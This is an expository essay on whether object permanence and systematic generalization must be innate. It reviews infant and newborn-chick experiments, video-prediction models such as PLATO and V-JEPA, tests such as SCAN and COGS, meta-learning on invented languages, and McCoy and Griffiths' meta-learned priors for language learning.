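People expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to continue to exist, an expectation psychologists call object permanence. Jean Piaget, who pioneered its study, found that infants do not search for hidden things until they are eight or nine months old, and concluded that the expectation develops at that age. Later researchers found signs of it in much younger infants and in newly hatched chicks, and object permanence became a central example in the case for innate knowledge. Researchers can now use networks that learn from video to test whether a learner without innate knowledge of object permanence could acquire the expectation.

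### Core knowledge

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) places six core knowledge systems between perception and belief. They resemble perception in working automatically and unconsciously from birth, and beliefs in covering things nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody is touching. Each system applies to one domain and centres on a few abstract properties. The object system, for example, treats cars and grapes alike as solid things that move along continuous paths. Spelke adds that the systems remain active throughout life and that other animals have them too, where researchers have looked, which suggests that they evolved long ago. On this account, children learn quickly because core knowledge already captures basic facts about what they are learning about.

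Young infants cannot report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. Typically, infants watch one event repeatedly until their interest drops, and then see two new ones. If they look longer at one of these, they presumably find it more novel or surprising. Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method with four-month-olds, showing them a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants later looked longer at two short pieces than at a whole rod, which suggests that they had expected a single rod behind the block. When the rod had stayed still, they looked equally long at both.

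When two objects of different shapes and colours take turns appearing from behind a screen, young infants seem no more surprised to find one object behind it than two. In these tasks they rely on motion and make little use of shape or colour. A nativist can argue that this looks more like the mistake of a specialized system than of a general learner that uses every regularity it finds.

Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested object permanence in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or completed the half circle, passing through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had seen that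 movement many times. They apparently expected the hidden box to be there and to block the screen.

Nativists argue that infants have this competence before experience could have taught it, so it must be innate, and that later learning builds on it. The evidence for the competence is open to question, because infants might look longer at the full swing only because it contains more movement. Showing them the full swing beforehand reduces this problem but may not remove it. The claim about timing is also doubtful, because a five-month-old has seen things disappear and reappear for months. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on newly hatched and newborn animals, accepts that human babies understand object permanence within months of birth, but notes that this is consistent with both early learning and unlearned ability.

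Animals raised in the dark provide better evidence on timing. Spelke describes experiments with the visual cliff, a platform between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, with a sheet of glass that makes both sides safe. Rats raised in darkness avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in darkness walked on both sides at first but began avoiding the deep side as their vision improved, although they had always walked there safely. These experiments concern depth, however, not hidden objects.

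In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that machines need something like the "start-up software" of infants, an early understanding of physical objects and of other people's minds. They left open whether infants are born with this understanding or learn it very early, because in either case it is available for most later learning. Their proposal is therefore compatible with both the core-knowledge and the learned-priors view. Chollet also used core knowledge, to decide what prior knowledge the puzzles in his benchmark could require.

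### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

Chicks can walk and search for things soon after hatching, so researchers can test them within days and control everything they see before then. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move them to chambers where the only object was a red shape on a display. The food was loose grain, because it does not keep its shape as an object does. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally their mother, and try to stay close to it. For four days the red shape moved around a virtual room, and nothing ever passed in front of it.

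From the fifth day, the chicks took two kinds of test. In one, two virtual screens rose from the floor and the shape moved behind one of them. In the other, a screen moved to the middle of the room, covered the shape, and returned to its place with the shape still behind it. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the shape in the first test, and seven of the eight did so in the second. The preference was weak by the second minute. A chick that went where it had last seen the shape would fail the second test, but it could pass by following the screen that had covered the shape.

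Wood and colleagues then raised eight more chicks with a shape that repeatedly went behind one of two screens. It always reappeared from behind the same screen for four of the chicks and from behind the opposite screen for the other four, which no continuous movement could explain. The second group saw this equally predictable pattern thousands of times without exception. In the tests, where the shape stayed hidden, both groups still spent more time near the screen it had gone behind. The researchers conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and that contrary experience does not easily change it.

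Each group had only four chicks, although the chicks averaged more than a thousand trials each. Chicks would also have made these choices if they had gone to the place where they last saw the shape. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that chicks have difficulty learning the unnatural rule than that they represent a hidden object.

Experience also matters more than the main result might suggest. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place had impaired object permanence. The chicks in the first experiment had never seen one object hide another, but they had watched objects move smoothly for four days. An empiricist could say that these chicks extended what they had learned about visible motion to hidden motion. This explanation fits the second experiment less well, because the chicks in the unnatural world had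 thousands of opportunities to learn that hidden motion was different.

Two-day-old chicks master only some aspects of object permanence, according to *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition. They seem to find it harder, for instance, to predict where a ball will come to rest from the direction it was moving when it disappeared. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognized virtual objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. This makes it more plausible that people recognize drawings easily partly because of experience.

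### Learning from video

Researchers adapted the looking-time method for networks. They show a network a possible video and an impossible one, as similar as they can make them, and measure how far its predictions are from what happens in each. They call this error surprise, and they count the network as right about a pair if the error is larger for the impossible video.

Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind used this method in 2022 to test PLATO, a system that represents a scene as a set of separate objects. Its data came with labels that marked which parts of the image belonged to which object and matched each object from one frame to the next. PLATO learned to summarize each object in 16 numbers and to predict how those numbers would change. The researchers tested whether it expected objects to continue to exist, move along continuous paths, not pass through one another, keep properties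 such as their shape, and change direction only when physics allows. They made the impossible videos by rearranging parts of possible ones. Both kinds contained the same frames and the same pairs of successive frames, so no frame or pair alone could show that a video was impossible.

PLATO's prediction errors were larger for the impossible videos than for the possible ones on all five principles. The training videos showed similar objects but none of the events in the test, and the equivalent of 28 hours of video was enough to produce a clear effect. Comparison networks that represented the whole scene with one set of numbers did much worse. Even one with more adjustable connections than PLATO beat chance on only two of the five principles. The infant researcher Susan Hespos told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

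This supports the view that a learner benefits from starting with objects, but PLATO started with less than Spelke's object system contains. Its designers supplied the division of scenes into objects and the tracking of those objects, and PLATO learned from video that objects persist and block one another. Piloto and colleagues add that a network can also learn from visual data how to divide a scene into objects. The comparison covered only a few networks without separate objects, so another general-purpose design might do better.

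V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, has no built-in division into objects. It consists of an encoder, which turns video into lists of numbers, and a predictor. During training, the researchers mask part of a video, and the predictor estimates the numbers that the encoder would produce for the missing part. Since it does not have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details that are hard to predict and of little importance. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, had it predict upcoming frames from earlier ones and defined its surprise as

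surprise = distance between the predicted and the observed representation

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, three benchmarks that pair possible and impossible videos, where guessing scores 50%. Untrained copies with random weights stayed near chance, so the architecture alone was not enough to produce these scores. A model that predicted pixels and two large language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. The researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave each model its best score on each principle, so the figures show performance under favourable conditions.

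V-JEPA did best on object permanence, continuity and constant shape. In a detailed test of a smaller version, Garrido and colleagues found no significant advantage over untrained networks for solidity, collisions or constant colour. Solidity is one of the main properties in Spelke's account of objects, so V-JEPA acquired only part of what she ascribes to infants. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the training videos may show too few interactions between objects, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

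A version trained on 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every principle tested. But each training run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. Garrido and colleagues, who include LeCun, conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. If their measure is sound, a general learner can acquire some of this understanding from video. That would weaken the claim that it must be innate because nobody could learn it. But as in Buckner's proposed contest, a network's success would not settle how infants acquire it.

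The result did not carry over to a harder benchmark. IntPhys 2 adds changing light and shadows, more natural obstructions and moving cameras, and people score about 96% on it. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) found that the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of video scored 54%. V-JEPA 2, a successor trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52%. In case the kind of video mattered more than the amount, they also trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. This model scored 50%, no better than guessing.

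Those 472 hours are only a sample of what a child sees. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had about a thousand hours of visual experience by three and a half months, when infants start to pass some tests of object permanence. The infant also chooses where to look and feels its own movements, and Su and colleagues suspect that a learner may need such information. The people who scored 96% on the test were presumably adults, so their score does not show how well infants would do. The low scores suggest that V-JEPA had not learned a general concept of a persisting object, but for these reasons they do not show that infants have innate knowledge.

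### What a video model keeps of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 represents an object that is no longer visible. They made videos of a ball moving across a patterned background, then hid the strip of the image ahead of the ball. The predictor filled in the hidden strip, and they checked whether the result was closer to the encoder's representation of a video in which the ball continued or one in which it vanished.

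In one version of the model, the prediction was at first closer to the world with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, that share had fallen to zero. A faint trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to affect the comparison. Results were better when the ball was stationary, but the prediction was still closer to the world with the ball in only 41% of scenes on average. Yet the same version scored 84% on IntPhys.

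The information was still available in the model's encoder. More than three seconds after a box closed over the ball, a simple readout of the encoder's numbers could still detect the ball inside with at least 91% accuracy. After half a second, the same readout found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes. One possible cause is that V-JEPA's training hides the same region throughout a clip and leaves neighbouring regions visible, so the predictor can often fill the gap from its surroundings at that moment without using the past. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the image, as in the original training, the ball stayed in this version's predictions for about a second, but two other sizes of the model still lost it almost at once.

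Further training changed what the models expected to persist. After 16,000 more steps on ordinary video, with the same general kind of mask, a smaller version continued to expect a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. In another experiment, the researchers trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on artificial scenes of balls in boxes. The model went from almost never expecting the ball in a moving box to always expecting it, even after nearly three seconds. A general learner can therefore acquire this expectation without a built-in object system, although the training scenes in the second experiment were much like those in the test.

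The new expectation also resisted contrary evidence. When the final frames showed that the ball was gone, the predictor still favoured the ball being present for much of the gap before them. The comparison with chicks is loose, because the chicks had days to learn from contrary evidence and the network did no learning during the test. But the result shows that a learned expectation can be hard to override, so this resistance alone is weak evidence that an expectation is innate.

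Training on scenes where boxes hid a ball raised the IntPhys score from 84% to 93%, but so did similar training where the ball was never hidden. Even training on scenes where objects jumped to a random position in every frame raised it to 89%. A high IntPhys score is therefore not enough to show that a model expects hidden objects to persist. This makes the 98% that Garrido and colleagues reported harder to interpret, although Xie and Alanwar did not test the original V-JEPA.

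The videos a model generates show how it expects objects to behave. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 kinds of computer-animated scene, many based on infant experiments. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and the model has to continue the video with each object still in its own box. The researchers trained a model on 1.5 million examples. Human raters then compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made each video. The new model came third, behind two commercial systems that effectively tied for first, although its videos had a much lower resolution.

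The ranking does not measure how often any model got the physics right. The test scenes came from the same 150 templates as the training scenes, with different colours, lighting and arrangements. The experiment shows that training on object permanence helps a video model with new scenes of the same kinds, which the interpolation view would also predict.

### Learning before birth

Infants and V-JEPA differ both as learners and in what they have experienced, and comparing them doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Pandey, Wood and Wood tried to separate them in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) by giving networks roughly what a chick sees. In an earlier experiment, chicks had spent a week with a single virtual object that turned through 60 degrees, and then recognized it from eleven new ranges of view. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt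 the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick. They trained vision transformers on these images without labels or built-in knowledge of objects or space.

The networks recognized the object from new views about as well as the chicks, or better. But to get answers from the networks, the researchers had to add a simple readout and train it on labelled images of the two test objects. In the main test, the readout learned from eleven of the twelve ranges of view, while the chicks had no labels and had seen one range. When the readout learned from a single range, the networks still did about as well as the chicks. The task tested recognition, not object permanence, so the result does not explain how chicks come to search for hidden things.

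A chick raised in a nearly empty chamber also gets more visual data than the setting suggests. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day if it is awake for half the day and learns from ten images a second. A nativist who argues that chicks succeed with almost no data has to count all of these images, even though most show the same object.

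Learning may begin before an animal sees anything. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity spread across the retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks, and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of them. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later layers to shapes, and each layer drew on a wider area of the image than the one before. Newborn visual systems also have these three features. The untrained networks had none of them, and they did not develop when the researchers shuffled the images so that the waves no longer moved smoothly.

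If brains learn from such waves, a feature can be present at birth and still be learned. This weakens the nativist inference that an early ability is innate, and the chick experiments depend on the same inference. But it shows only that general learning could produce this structure, so Pandey and colleagues go further than their evidence when they say that genes need not play a central role. They tested edges and shapes, not whether the networks expected hidden objects to persist.

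The training objective also relied on the useful assumption that the world usually changes little from one moment to the next. It rewarded the networks for giving similar representations to images less than a third of a second apart. Marcus would count this assumption as part of the innate algorithm. Buckner could accept it as domain-general, since sounds and sensations of touch also tend to change gradually. The same assumption might help an animal to treat an object as one continuing thing, but it doesn't cover what happens behind a screen.

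Wood and colleagues had suggested that retinal waves might prepare chicks to expect persisting objects. The waves hold together and move along continuous paths, much as objects do, and what chicks learn from them could become fixed during a critical period, after which contrary experience has little effect. Spelke also allows that prenatal activity may produce or sharpen innate abilities. If this explanation is right, chicks hatch with an expectation learned from patterns that their own bodies produced and that evolution may have shaped. Spelke would still be right that chicks have the expectation before they see their first object, even though a fairly general learning process produced it, as empiricists claim.

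## New combinations of known words

Someone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" also understands "jump twice" the first time they hear it. Researchers call this ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts systematic generalization. It applies to anything people can talk about, so it is much more general than an expectation about hidden objects. A nativist can still argue that it depends on an innate mental format in which separate symbols fill separate places. In Marcus's formula, that format would belong to *r*, the innate formats of representation.

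In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument against neural networks on the ability to understand new combinations of known words. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands this sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that represents the first sentence by putting three names into a relation can represent the second by rearranging the names. A neural network need not represent the names separately, so it could in principle handle one sentence and fail on the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but they objected that nothing about networks explains why human minds always do.

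### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test. Their data set, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. Two of the pairs are:

- "jump thrice" → JUMP JUMP JUMP
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

The results come from recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. Transformers have largely replaced these networks, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands, about 840, was enough for 93% accuracy.

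Commands that required longer action sequences were much harder. Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% right when the answer took 24 to 48 actions. Stopping too early caused only some of the errors. When Lake and Baroni made the best network continue to the correct length, its accuracy rose to only 60.2%.

In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the training data contained "jump" only as a complete command, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. On new commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. When "turn left" was the command shown only on its own, the best score was 90.3%, because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP occurred only as a complete answer, so the training data fitted both the rule that "jump" combines like "walk" and the rule that "jump"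 always stands alone.

Adding a few combinations to the training data helped, but only gradually. After training on eight different commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Even networks that scored well could have odd gaps. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

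In Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), a network has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Networks did better with new words in familiar sentence structures than with new structures. To test new structures, some test sentences use phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects, while the training sentences contain them only as objects. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affect the scores, so a failure on the test doesn't always mean that the network failed to understand the sentence.

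### Practice with invented languages

Lake and Baroni suggested in the first SCAN paper that a network might discover general rules if it trained in many environments with similar rules. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks to get better at learning new ones. Because the correct answers change from task to task, learning how to find them helps the network more than storing them in its weights, which it can do in ordinary training on a single task.

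In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried this with small invented languages. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a standard transformer on a long series of episodes:

1. A program draws a small grammar at random. Four words each name a colour, and three more stand for functions, such as repeating or rearranging the colours of neighbouring words.
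2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples, each a phrase with the matching row of coloured circles, and 10 queries.
3. The network receives the study examples together with a query and has to produce the right row of circles. As an easier exercise, it also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the right answers more likely. The next episode has a different grammar, in which the same words usually mean something else.

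The network trained on 100,000 such grammars. Knowing a word's meaning in one episode does not help in the next, so only the skill of inferring a grammar from examples carries over. For the final test, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network a new grammar.

Suppose an episode contains these study examples:

- dax → red
- wif → green
- lug → blue
- zup → yellow
- dax fep → red red red
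- wif blicket dax → green red green
- dax kiki lug → blue red

The word "fep" makes the colour before it appear three times. "Blicket" repeats the colour on its left after the colour on its right, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. "Zup", which means yellow, appears only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN. The answer to "zup fep" is yellow yellow yellow. A harder query is "wif blicket zup kiki lug". The first three words give green yellow green, and "kiki" then moves blue to the front, so the answer is blue green yellow green. In the real test, further examples showed that "kiki" applies last.

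Twenty-five people took the same test and answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. The network got 82.4% right when its answers were sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. On answers longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The best of ten trained networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. Ordinary training on the 14 study examples alone produced no correct answers in ten runs.

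The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately trained it to. One was to give a single circle for each word, as if "fep" were a colour, which accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. Another was to keep the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have swapped them. In a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with one based on these two mistakes, a share they chose to match human accuracy. The similarity therefore shows that a network can acquire human biases from data, but is much weaker evidence that it reasons as people do.

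People brought expectations to the task as well. Lake and Baroni asked another 29 people to guess the meanings of seven phrases without seeing any examples. All but two gave a different answer for each phrase, and 18 used one circle per word. The participants were adults with decades of language practice, so the experiment does not show whether such expectations are innate.

### Results on the older tests

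For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling word meanings. In one SCAN episode, "walk" might mean JUMP and "jump" might mean LOOK. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for a transformer trained in the ordinary way and for one trained with their method.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new verb "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combination "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
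| SCAN, new combination "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The shuffling removes the feature of the data that misled the recurrent networks. Once "walk" can mean JUMP, that action appears in every kind of sequence, as LTURN did before, and "jump" no longer stands out as a word that always appears alone. But the researchers decided which words could exchange meanings. In SCAN these were four verbs and two directions, while words like "twice" and "after" kept their meanings. In COGS they were classes such as common nouns and proper names. Lake and Baroni argue that a learner could discover such classes from how words are used, but their network did not have to. Other methods have also reached nearly perfect scores on these tests, but according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), they need either extra training data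 or drastic changes in architecture that nobody has shown to work more widely.

Even with shuffling, the network got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network can handle a query that differs from the study examples in its episode, but only if the episode as a whole resembles the training episodes.

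### How far the practised skill reaches

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without the human-like mistakes. They kept the study examples from the original test but generated 100 new queries. They ran each query with every assignment of words to colours, which should not affect accuracy. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

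One of the difficult queries corresponds to "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep" in the episode above, where the answer is yellow yellow yellow green yellow green. The network got it right for only 46% of the assignments. It was right 62% of the time when the colour that had appeared only by itself was green, but only 16% of the time when that colour was yellow. The network had succeeded on a similar query from the original test, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". But the answer to that query is six yellow circles regardless of the order in which one applies the functions, so its success there is weak evidence that it had learned the order.

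Changing the functions caused more serious failures. During training, every function had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn a word meaning "repeat nine times" or one meaning "repeat once". It may have failed at nine because it had never written such a long answer, as with the long sums, but that cannot explain its failure at one. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any functions that produced four circles. It could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although its training had included functions that produced three and five.

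The network's failure with four repetitions is a problem for both the interpolation view and the idea that the network had learned a general skill. Four lies between three and five by the obvious measure, so a system that interpolates should have managed it. The network seems to have learned each number of repetitions as a separate rule rather than learning to count. However, Lake and Baroni reported that their best network could infer some rules absent from its training, so the limit is not absolute.

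In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found other errors. In its worst episode, the network answered 41% of queries correctly and confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times". The only example of the first word also contained the second, and its answer was six circles. If both words had meant "three times", the answer would have been nine circles. A learner that checked its guess against the example would have noticed the mismatch, but the network answers in a single pass. Woydt and colleagues argue that such systems need to test and correct the rules they infer, and they see progress in this direction in language models trained to reason.

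### Practice or a built-in prior?

Supporters of the method think these experiments show that an ordinary network can become systematic through practice. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that earlier networks failed because their training never rewarded them for handling new combinations. Rewarding that behaviour and giving the network enough practice at it was sufficient, without adding symbols or rules to the architecture.

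Critics reply that the researchers moved the rules from the architecture into the training data. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that every word and function in the final test also occurred during training. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes a formal connection between meta-learning and Bayesian inference, which updates prior expectations in light of evidence. Training on many tasks gives a network a prior over tasks. On this reading, the people who wrote the program that generates the grammars defined the prior.

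If the network had only memorized grammars, it should have failed on a new combination of functions. Woydt and colleagues give some reason to suspect memorization. Of the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni used to check progress during training, 179 had the same combination of functions as a training grammar and differed only in words and colours. But Lake and Baroni excluded the grammar used in the human comparison from training under any choice of words and colours. The network therefore combined familiar functions in a new way when it succeeded on that grammar.

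The network seems to have learned to recombine the kinds of rule it practised, but gained little ability to learn other kinds. If it had acquired a general ability to infer rules, leaving out "repeat four times" should not have mattered. Irie and Lake accept that meta-learning has this limit and suggest that larger models may need to practise on more varied problems.

This supports the learned-priors view, since the same architecture failed completely without the earlier episodes. It supports moderate empiricism only in part, because the network learned its expectations from experience, but people designed that experience to teach them. An empiricist account of human language has to show that a child's ordinary experience provides similar practice. Irie and Lake suggest it might, because children often need to use a new word soon after hearing it, but they know of no successful model trained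 on realistic episodes of this kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question also remains open. They asked why no mind understands only one of the two sentences about Ann, Bill and Claire. A network that behaves systematically after the right training does not explain this unless something guarantees that every mind gets such training. But the experiments count against the further claim that an ordinary network cannot learn to combine words systematically at all.

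### Language models and later tests

Ordinary text may give large language models some of the same practice. As Irie and Lake point out, a text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations, and working out what the term means helps a model predict the next word. In Lake and Baroni's trial, however, GPT-4 got only 58% of the answers right on their invented language.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from words to shapes on a grid. In one episode, L-shaped objects might move down, green objects might flip over, and objects near a grey marker might grow. The study examples show each change separately and in pairs. The network then has to apply all three to a green L-shaped object near the marker. The combinations of changes in the test did not occur in training.

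A transformer with 5.7 million adjustable weights got 78.3% of the test grids exactly right, and its average over four divisions of the data was 86.7%. GPT-4o got 1.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.7% and o3-mini 0.5%. These models are now old, and they had not practised the task, while the small network had trained on more than 80,000 episodes. A language model already trained on similar puzzles improved from 0.7% to 78.2% when it trained further on the test's study examples, a form of test-time adaptation. Without the examples that combined two changes, the small network's average fell to 21.0%, so it was much better at going from two changes to three than from one to three.

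As with the Tower of Hanoi, it is hard to know how new a combination is to a language model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoided this problem by showing the models every case and asking for a program that produces them all. Each input was a string of four letters, and each letter determined four squares of a 4 × 4 pattern. Programs scored high if they treated the letters separately and low if they listed the 16 cases or gave wrong answers.

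o3-mini scored 96 out of 100 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when each controlled a column, and 1 when each controlled four scattered squares. Its programs nearly always gave the right output, so in the harder versions it had mostly listed the cases, even though the underlying rule was equally simple each time. Rows are easier to pick out in text because their symbols are next to each other, so the model may have had more trouble finding the parts than combining them.

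Language models can also follow rules that conflict with familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with rare or unknown features to several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen, but gave them no examples of correct output. Performance varied widely, but some translations matched the answer key exactly, and each rule was clearly followed by at least one model. This is good evidence against the claim that such models only reproduce common sequences of words, although it does not show that they apply new rules reliably.

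In most of these tests, the input specifies which parts to combine. For example, "jump twice" includes both the action and the number of times to do it. Qi, Ye and Bian removed this help in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) by giving transformers two 6 × 6 boards of digits and asking for a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves include shifting a row and rotating a small block, and one move can partly undo another.

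The largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems. On a set that included many problems where moves hid one another's effects, it solved 55.3%, and on the hardest third of these only 15.8%. The gap remained even when the solutions were no longer than those in training. It largely disappeared when Qi and colleagues supplied all but the last move, or limited how much the moves could interfere with one another. The network had learned all the moves and could often combine them, but it was much less able to find the right combination when the boards contained few clues.

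## Learned priors and language from few examples

Language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much language as a child hears (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, 2025). Nativists such as Noam Chomsky attribute the difference to children's innate expectations about what languages are like. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths tested whether meta-learning could give a network useful expectations, so that it could then learn new languages from fewer examples. Meta-learning only supplies the network's starting weights, which keep changing as in ordinary training, whereas the weights of Lake and Baroni's network were frozen when it was given a new grammar.

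### One loop inside another

A formal language is a set of strings that fit a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The English phrase "under the vase on the table in the library" has a similar pattern, with A as a preposition and B as a noun phrase. A Bayesian program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi can learn many such patterns from ten strings or fewer, because it looks for a short definition that would produce the strings. But the search takes up to seven days for a single language, and the program is far from able to learn English.

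McCoy and Griffiths set out to give a neural network similar expectations in three steps:

1. Choose a prior. A program builds definitions of languages at random from a few operations, such as joining symbols, choosing between them, repeating a pattern (recursion), or making distant parts of a string match (synchrony). Definitions with few operations are the most probable.
2. Draw 25,000 languages from this prior, and strings from each language.
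3. Train a network to predict the next symbol in these languages with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that looks for starting weights from which the network can learn any of them quickly.

The third step nests one optimization inside another. In slightly simplified form:

within a language: φ ← φ − α × ∇φ E_train(φ), starting from φ = θ

across languages: θ ← θ − γ × ∇θ E_test(φ′)

Here θ is the set of starting weights, and φ is the weights of a temporary copy that learns one language. E_train is the copy's error on training strings from that language. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope of the error, or how much it would change with a small change in each weight, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the one on the left. The copy moves down the slope, and α sets the size of its steps. After 1 to 20 steps, each based on ten strings, its weights are φ′. E_test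 is this trained copy's error on other strings from the same language. The outer loop then shifts θ slightly so that a copy starting from the new θ would have ended with a smaller test error, and γ sets the size of the shift. The loop discards the trained copy and moves on to the next language.

A network with one weight and two languages shows how MAML differs from training on everything at once. Suppose the error is (φ − 4)² on the first language and 2(φ − 6)² on the second. Ordinary training on both would settle at 5.33, where the total error is smallest. In MAML, a separate copy of the network learns each language. If each copy takes one step with α = 0.25, the starting weight moves halfway to 4 on the first language and exactly to 6 on the second. MAML minimizes the error after learning rather than before, so the best starting weight is 4. McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary training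 on all 25,000 languages together, and it worked much less well.

### Results on formal languages and English

The test used 56 formal languages that were not used in meta-training. A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many strings as the Bayesian program to reach the same score. A network with meta-learned starting weights needed only slightly more strings than the program and took at most five minutes per language. The two networks had the same design and learned each language by the same procedure, so the advantage came from the starting weights.

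*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest of one of the published networks on the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. The network scored 0.68 out of 1 after ten strings, 0.84 after 100, and 1 after 1,000. The score depends on the 25 most probable strings in the language and on how many of the network's own 25 most probable strings are valid.

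McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between at each point. Starting from the meta-learned weights lowered it from 19.75 to 19.66. Such a small gain is not surprising, since starting weights matter less when there is plenty of data. The preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023), gives figures for smaller amounts of text. Meta-learning lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 with a thirty-second of the text and a small network, and from 23.4 to 22.7 with half of the text and the largest network.

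The formal languages had at most ten symbols and the English text had 17,096 different words, so the researchers had to replace the network's input and output layers with random ones. The meta-learned weights that carried over were therefore in the layers between. They helped mainly with recursion, where a pattern repeats inside a sentence. The network with these weights was usually better at recognizing that "is blue" can complete "The book on the chair in the room" but not "The book was on the chair in the room", especially when the sentence contained many phrases like "on the chair". Without the recursion items, its accuracy on one set of sentence pairs was 73.1%, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary network.

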